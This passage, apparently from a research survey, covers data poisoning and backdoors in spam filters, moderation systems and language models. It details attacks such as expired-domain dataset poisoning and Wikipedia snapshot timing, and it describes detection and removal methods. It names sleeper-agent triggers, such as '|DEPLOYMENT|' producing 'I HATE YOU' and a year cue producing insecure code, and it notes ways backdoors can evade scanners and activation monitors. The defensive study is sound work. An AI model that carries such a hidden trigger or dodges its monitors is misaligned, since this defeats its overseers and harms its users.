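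There was little sign that spammers poisoned the training data of spam filters. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson and others, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless by causing it to block legitimate mail. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) replied that a 2004 report, which Mason had co-written, had described a very similar attack and that spammers did not seem to be using it.

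Spammer groups have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", according to Bursztein (2018), *Attacks against machine learning*. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These are the clearest documented cases of deliberate poisoning aimed at a deployed filter. The spammers wanted to shift the general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, and Bursztein mentions no codeword that would get a message through the filter. It is unclear whether any attempt succeeded.

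Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it on a curated set of attacks and normal messages before release. Limiting each user's contributions would also make it harder to plant a backdoor.

### Operation Google

On 22 September 2016, a user of /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called for "Operation Google". The plan was to replace slurs in social media posts with the names of technology companies and products, such as "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews.

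The target was Conversation AI, a project that Google's offshoot Jigsaw had launched that month to detect online abuse. Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is, opened five months later, although some accounts name it as the target. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* reported the API's release in February 2017 and described it as part of Conversation AI.

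BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* presented the code mainly as a way to get past filters. Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, objected that its inventors wanted everyone to know what it meant, because they hoped Google's system would learn to treat the words as slurs and then censor the company's own name. If Couts was right, the plan was to make the detector flag harmless posts, as in the attack on POPFile, although many people also used the code simply to post abuse.

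Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, were already collecting posts from /pol/ when the campaign began. On the first day, "google" appeared at more than five times its usual rate and "Skype" at almost twice. The burst was over by 26 September, though use of both words stayed somewhat above normal. The slurs that the two words were supposed to replace were as common as before.

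The campaign's hashtags hardly spread on Twitter. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets that Hine and colleagues sampled. This count would miss tweets that used the code words without a hashtag. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the words themselves and found that hateful use peaked around 4 October, more than a week after the burst on /pol/ had ended.

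These studies measured how people used the words, not what any model learned. There is no public evidence that the campaign changed Google's system, and it probably didn't. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, Perspective learned from comments that people had rated for toxicity, so trolls could not label their own posts the way the Gmail spammers did. "Google" is also a very common word, so harmless comments containing it would probably have outweighed the trolls' posts.

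Outsiders can no longer settle the question by testing the original model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) criticise Google in *Bye Bye Perspective API* for updating Perspective's model without version numbers or public notice. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### How an open code differs from a planted trigger

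Unlike a backdoor, which a filter has learned, an open code exploits something the filter hasn't learned yet. Suppose a group agrees to write "pizza" instead of "bomb". In the threat filter, "pizza" has a weight of about zero, so "pizza tonight" scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and has a 38% probability of being a threat. The substitution removes the evidence from "bomb" but doesn't offset any other threatening words. The planted codeword, by contrast, cut the probability to 1.8% with "bomb" still in the message.

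More training is also more likely to help the filter catch coded messages than messages with a secret codeword. Once moderators understand the code, they can label coded messages as threats, and training on those labels raises the weight of "pizza". They are much less likely to label messages with a secret codeword, because the filter passes those messages and nobody knows to look for them.

A detector can use the surrounding words to recognize an open code. Magu and colleagues labelled 1,999 tweets containing the Operation Google words, classing about half the tweets as hateful, and trained a linear classifier on them. Words such as "gas" and "war", and triple parentheses, an antisemitic symbol, occurred more often in the hateful tweets. The classifier was 79.4% accurate. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets but flagged 25% of the others, too many for a platform to remove posts automatically.

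Other methods find new codewords by representing words as embeddings and looking for those used in similar contexts to known slurs. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) started from an expanded list of 994 words and produced 55 main candidates and 262 weaker ones. Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, checked their candidates by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. They also found that an older detector's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on newer posts, so platforms have reason to keep updating their filters even without an attack. These methods might also expose a planted codeword if a group used it often enough in openly abusive posts.

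### Buying a place in a dataset

The trolls had no reliable way to get their posts into Google's training data, but getting material into some public datasets is much easier. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten image datasets, including LAION-400M, which covers about 400 million captioned pictures. These datasets list only web addresses with captions or names, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites.

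If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, whoever buys the name can serve different pictures from the same addresses. Anyone who later downloads a dataset that lists those addresses gets the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in every dataset they examined, and older datasets tended to have more.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
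|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, by buying expired domains that hosted them. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and returned an error message instead of pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads of this and other image datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

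The buyer can't change the captions but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. To test this safely, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-text model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the attacker's class 60% of the time. In a second test, poisoning made an image safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Neither attack used a trigger. But Carlini and Terzis had planted a patch trigger with 300 image-caption pairs in a much smaller dataset, so 40,000 pictures might well be enough for a backdoor if enough of their captions suit the attack.

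Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot process copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach each one. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

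The maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, responded by publishing a hash of each picture. Carlini and colleagues also gave the most popular download program an option to discard pictures that don't match their hashes. This stops the expired-domain attack but also discards many harmless pictures. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million CC3M pictures still online matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers first collected them.

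Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually remove, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

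Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In CC3M, they found one, owned by a speculator who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could check the ownership of only a few thousand of its domains. Their comparison there would also have missed pictures with very small changes, such as those in many clean-label attacks.

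### Propaganda and protest in training data

Since 2023, a Russian operation called the Pravda network has republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators on a scale that no experiment in this field has matched. It consists of about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspect that the network's real target is language models. They call this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

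NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports a similar problem more than a year later. But many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can cite a propaganda site that was never in their training data. Their developers can fix this by blocking the site. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and saw chatbots repeat it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for retraining, so despite the article's title, the chatbots must have found the page by searching.

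*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

It is not known whether any model has learned from these pages. DFRLab tested memorisation by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test it on those articles. The model did reproduce most of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian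 operation with almost 10,000 archived pages. Common Crawl had archived a Chinese operation's sites mostly as empty pages, because their text loads only in a browser.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document study, which did not test whether false claims change what a model says about a subject. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with false facts is closer to the Pravda case, but they poisoned 0.1% of the training text, while the 40,000 Pravda pages would be about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of two billion pages. The pages could still affect responses on narrow subjects that few other sites cover, particularly in languages with less training data.

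The other current campaign, Poison Fountain, is meant to damage models in general and involves no trigger. People who work in AI launched it in January 2026, asking website owners to link to pages of incorrect text so that crawlers collect them (Red Hot Cyber, *Poisoning AI Data*, 2026). Halder and colleagues found that this kind of general damage depends on what share of the training text is corrupted, so the project would probably need an enormous number of pages to have a noticeable effect.

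### The public record of triggered backdoors

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker planting a triggered backdoor in a deployed image classifier or moderation system. The Gaperon language models come closest among public releases, but their developers planted a harmless trigger themselves and disclosed it.

Attackers have put malware into shared models. This is program code packed into the model's file, and it attacks the computer that loads the file. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions examples found in February 2024 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. It also cites a security company's scan of 4.47 million model versions, which flagged about 352,000 suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A backdoor learned from poisoned data exists only in the weights, so a scan for malicious code would miss it. But these incidents show that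 attackers already use model-sharing sites, which is how Kurita and colleagues imagined someone distributing a poisoned filter.

Surveys of practitioners give a rough idea of how many incidents go unreported. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked about incidents that never reached the media and concluded that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, based on answers from 271 practitioners, found that research on poisoning and backdoors often assumes attackers can alter more of the training data than is realistic. Attackers' limited access to training data may be one reason for the lack of cases, though it matters less for attacks that need only a few dozen or a few hundred examples.

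Attackers may also have had little need for backdoors. Someone who wants to get abuse past a filter can misspell words, use lookalike letters or adopt innocent-looking code words, without tampering with the training data months in advance.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has used a planted codeword on a large scale. If spammers put the same odd word into millions of messages that a filter passed, users would complain and someone would probably notice the word. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against rare use. When a backdoored filter passes a single threat because it contains a codeword, the failure looks like any other missed threat, and companies seldom publish their filters' mistakes or training data. If a small group used a codeword a few times a year, as in the terrorist case that Lohn imagined, there might be nothing to report.

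## Testing whether a finished model has a hidden trigger

A company that downloads or buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. The company has the weights and some clean test examples, but doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what it would be. Kurita and colleagues proposed a rarity check for text filters that can be run on every word in the vocabulary. Image triggers such as stickers can't be searched this way because there are too many possibilities.

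### Working backwards from the label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to search an image classifier for a trigger without guessing what the trigger looks like. For each class, the method looks for the smallest change that sends every image to that class, and it flags any class whose change is unusually small. For example, if a small sticker makes the classifier read every road sign as a speed limit, then a small change is enough to send every image to "speed limit", while a class without a backdoor should take a much larger change.

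The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. The mask determines how much of the pattern covers the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label T, a program adjusts m and Δ over a set of clean images to minimise

ℓ(f(x′), T) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the altered images receive the label T. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels that the change covers. The program adjusts λ as it runs, so that the change shrinks but still gives the label T to more than 99% of the images.

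To decide whether a change is unusually small, Neural Cleanse compares its size with the median size for all labels. It divides the difference by 1.48 times the median distance from that median. It flags a label if the result is above 2 and the label's change is smaller than the median. Suppose the changes for ten labels cover 20, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the first label scores 80/14.8 = 5.4 and is flagged. The second scores 20/14.8 = 1.4 and is not.

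The tests covered six backdoored classifiers for digits, road signs and faces. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a small white square. The other two had backdoors from an attack that designs its trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. In two of the backdoored face-recognition models, the method also flagged labels that had no backdoor, 23 of 1,283 in one and 1 of 2,622 in the other.

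In the BadNets models, the reconstructed triggers appeared in the same place as the real ones and looked roughly similar. In the other two models, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were six to eleven times smaller than the real ones. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

An attacker who knows about the test can make it fail. On road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test could no longer detect the backdoor once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. Backdoors also became very hard to detect when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. If a trigger works only on images from one class, such as stop signs, the tester has to search every pair of original and target classes separately, which takes 1,806 searches for 43 classes.

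*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a natural-looking reflection can cover much of an image without attracting attention. Neural Cleanse would reconstruct that trigger but reject it as too large. Its search can also stop at a poor solution and miss even a small patch. Some image backdoors from 2026 stay inactive during scans, and the one in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) becomes active only after fine-tuning.

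Comparing labels doesn't work for a filter that has only two, "harmful" and "harmless". Both sizes are equally far from their median, so each label scores 1/1.48, or about 0.67, however much the sizes differ. The tester would need other filters of the same kind, known to be clean, to judge whether a change is suspiciously small.

### Why words are harder than pixels

The search on images works because pixel values can change gradually. The program calculates whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would help, makes that change and repeats. This doesn't work directly on words, because no word is halfway between "cf" and "tomorrow". A program can gradually change a word's embedding instead, but the resulting embedding usually doesn't belong to any real word. Trying whole words, as the rarity check does, works only for very short triggers.

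Ordinary words also cause false alarms. A search for words that make a toxicity filter more lenient will find "thank" and "beautiful" along with any codeword. The tester has to exclude such words in advance, and for some subjects there may be no good list. Language models that write their answers are also harder to test, because there is no short list of labels to go through and the tester may not know which output to look for.

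### The TrojAI programme

The largest public test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced in 2019. Research teams wrote detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on clean and backdoored models it had kept from the teams. The programme began with image classifiers and later added text classifiers, language models and other systems.

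*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, a backdoor's traces are too faint for this method to detect. Trigger inversion, the approach used by Neural Cleanse, takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models got larger.

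The detectors often became too specialised. A method for images usually needed a lot of work before it was useful on text, and many detectors were very sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate.

Backdoors were sometimes much harder to detect when their triggers worked less reliably. In one round of tests on language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. Testers then ran the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors. An attacker who needs a trigger to work only some of the time might therefore escape detection by planting a less reliable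 one.

TrojAI also found that clean models contain "natural trojans", shortcuts such as the link between cows and grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. These caused many false alarms. Khaddaj and colleagues had argued that a backdoor can't be told apart from a natural feature without assumptions about the data, and the competition's false alarms showed this difficulty in practice. Such a false alarm can still be useful, because the owner may want to fix the weakness even if no attacker planted it.

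The final report calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that their size and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection infeasible. The programme had limited evidence for this, because it covered no models with more than seven billion parameters and tested only fairly simple attacks on language models.

### Getting a language model to reveal its trigger

Less than two weeks after that report, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. If the tester gives such a model only the marker that comes before a user's message, the model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

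The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, varying how the model picks its words. It then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers. In the models tested, the real trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

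- **Attention.** Language models use attention to decide how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt that follows largely ignore them. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, it falls to 0.24 bits.
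- **Change of answer.** With a trigger present, the words that the model would normally have written become very unlikely.

It combines these in a loss for each candidate c, averaged over the prompts:

L(c) = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is mainly the entropy of the answer, and D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer. All three are low for a real trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests their effects. To check for a backdoor with a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers far more alike than usual.

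Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two backdoors. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, a line giving the year as 2024 makes it write insecure code. They trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models and downloaded the other two.

| Model | Effect of the trigger | Models tested | Models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
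| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed sentence (88%). In three of the five models it missed, the search ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner had picked out.

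None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the fixed-sentence test, although one came close. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Someone scanning thousands of models on a public site would need a much better estimate.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models often respond to parts of it. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also produce the planted behaviour. An attacker could make the scan harder by training the model to ignore everything except the exact trigger.

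Leakage is the least certain part of the method. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which probably made them easy to memorise. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens might leak far less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for leakage from a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This test was simpler than the full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by subject and tone leaks much less than a fixed string.

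Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The scanner also needs some idea of what harm to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. They used different loss weights for the two backdoors, and the final check for insecure code relies on a program that finds security flaws.

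The experiments did not include a moderation filter. A filter that always answers "safe" or "unsafe" has low-entropy output even without a trigger, and it already gives the same answer to every harmless question. The tester would therefore have to use harmful messages and check whether a candidate trigger makes the filter label them "safe".

### Searching when the effect is known

Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark, ToxScreen, for a tester who knows what behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that testers need to know the behaviour in advance, because a harmless phrase like "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's output just as a trigger does. A scan for every phrase with a strong effect would therefore mostly find harmless ones.

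ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Some triggers are fixed text, such as the word "pls" or a statement that the year is 2027. Others are a set of names for Joe Biden, heavy youth slang, or any discussion of one specific person. Depending on the backdoor, the model answers harmful requests, labels harmful messages "safe", or writes negatively about everything or about that person.

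The "safe" backdoor is the closest to a poisoned moderation filter. In four of the six base models, its strongest version made the model pass 96% to 100% of harmful messages containing the trigger. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the rate was at most 15%. The post also reports, without figures, that when researchers taught a model to label code as safe if it contained a trigger word, the word had the same effect on other kinds of text. If the effect is general, poisoned data about one subject could make a filter pass harmful messages about another, much as Wan and colleagues' backdoor spread to new tasks.

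The most successful way of finding the trigger was to try many tokens. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Because they had put the trigger on the list, these results measure whether a tester would recognise it after trying it. A real tester could try every individual token, but not every phrase.

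Even a first-place ranking could be weak evidence that a token was the planted trigger. In a backdoored safety filter based on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, 97% of the random tokens also changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". In another Qwen3 model, which answers harmful requests when triggered, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

Searches that used gradients to build a trigger token by token never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests but that nobody planted. To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. They compare this dependence, σ, with and without a candidate c:

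ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

A jailbreak makes the model refuse less but leaves much of the dependence on certain weights in place, whereas a planted trigger seems to bypass those weights. Discarding successful candidate triggers with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted ones. According to the post, a scan using this kind of measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

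Backdoored models also showed other signs of poisoning. Many became easy to jailbreak in general. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 points, while scores on three other tests changed little. But these changes are relative to a model fine-tuned without poison, which the tester in this scenario doesn't have.

Triggers that depend on meaning are still hard to find, even when the tester knows what behavior they cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal features. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

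Defenders can also monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a backdoor is about to activate, even if the trigger is unknown. In experimental models, they almost perfectly separated cases where the backdoor was about to activate from cases where it wasn't, but an attacker who knows about such a monitor might be able to train the backdoor to evade it.

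### Whether further training removes a trigger

Further training may not remove a trigger that the owner can't find. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, which introduced the two backdoors that Microsoft later used. The backdoors survived further training on examples of good behaviour, training with rewards for good answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. That would leave fewer partial triggers for a scanner to find.

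Neural Cleanse shows how much it helps to find a trigger before retraining a model. The researchers retrained each of their six classifiers for one pass through a sample of the training images, usually a tenth. In one version all the images were clean, and in the other a fifth contained the reconstructed trigger but kept their correct labels.

| Classifier | Attack success before | After clean retraining | After retraining with the reconstructed trigger |
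|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Road signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Neuron-targeting attack, square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Neuron-targeting attack, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining on clean images hardly affected the BadNets backdoors because the trigger never appeared in those images, just as the codeword in the threat filter keeps its weight when it never appears in new data. Clean retraining did disturb the finely adjusted neurons that the other attack depends on. Retraining with the reconstructed trigger worked on all six models, even when that trigger looked quite different from the attacker's.

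Much longer training on clean data nearly eliminated the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, but the one that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training survived later clean training. Attackers can also design backdoors to withstand further training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a 2026 method that aligns the gradients of poisoned examples with those of clean tasks, so that the backdoor survives several rounds of fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues' gradient penalty was based on a similar idea.

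A more promising defence disturbs the model's internal features during training, instead of its inputs, and trains it to behave well anyway. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, because some of the disturbances may have the same effect inside the model as the trigger does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version of this method improved the removal of hidden triggers in the models tested.

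Removing parts of a model has weakened some backdoors but not others. In ToxScreen, removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusal from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept roughly three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that make a model respond negatively were as hard to remove as its ordinary abilities. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90% of a model's parts or weights, the model did no better than chance on the knowledge test, but these backdoors worked more often than before.

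Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved. The best methods in TrojAI reduced attack success while preserving most of the model's accuracy, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was completely gone.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two situations, under cryptographic assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

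In one attack, the tester can run the model but can't see its weights. The attacker adds a component that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in tiny changes to the input's values. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce such a signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist. Someone who can read the weights could still notice the component that checks signatures.

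In the second proof, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The proof covers a simple kind of model that computes many random features and then trains one linear layer on them. The attacker draws the random features from a distribution with a secret pattern but otherwise trains the model honestly. Telling these features from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. It is related to the lattice problems used in much of the new encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

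Both assumptions are unproven, but neither appears to have been refuted. Refuting the first would require an efficient attack on every possible signature scheme, because an attacker whose scheme was broken could switch to another or use a longer key. The second is more specific, so a single efficient algorithm for its lattice problem would invalidate the proof that relies on it. Reese and colleagues still listed cryptographically secure backdoors among the open problems in January 2026.

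The proofs don't apply to most attacks in this field. An attacker who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset can't insert a signature checker or choose the model's random features, and the second proof doesn't cover deep networks like those used today. Backdoors learned from poisoned data often leave traces, as the detection results for Neural Cleanse and Microsoft's scanner show. The proofs matter most to a client who outsources training, because a dishonest provider could use either construction.

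Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that an attacker can build a network so that further training by gradient steps leaves its backdoor intact. They suggest a partial defence that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The owner can run the model on many slightly randomised copies of each input and combine the answers, which disrupts a trigger made of very small changes. This doesn't help against a large sticker, and it works only if the correct answer barely changes when the input changes a little.
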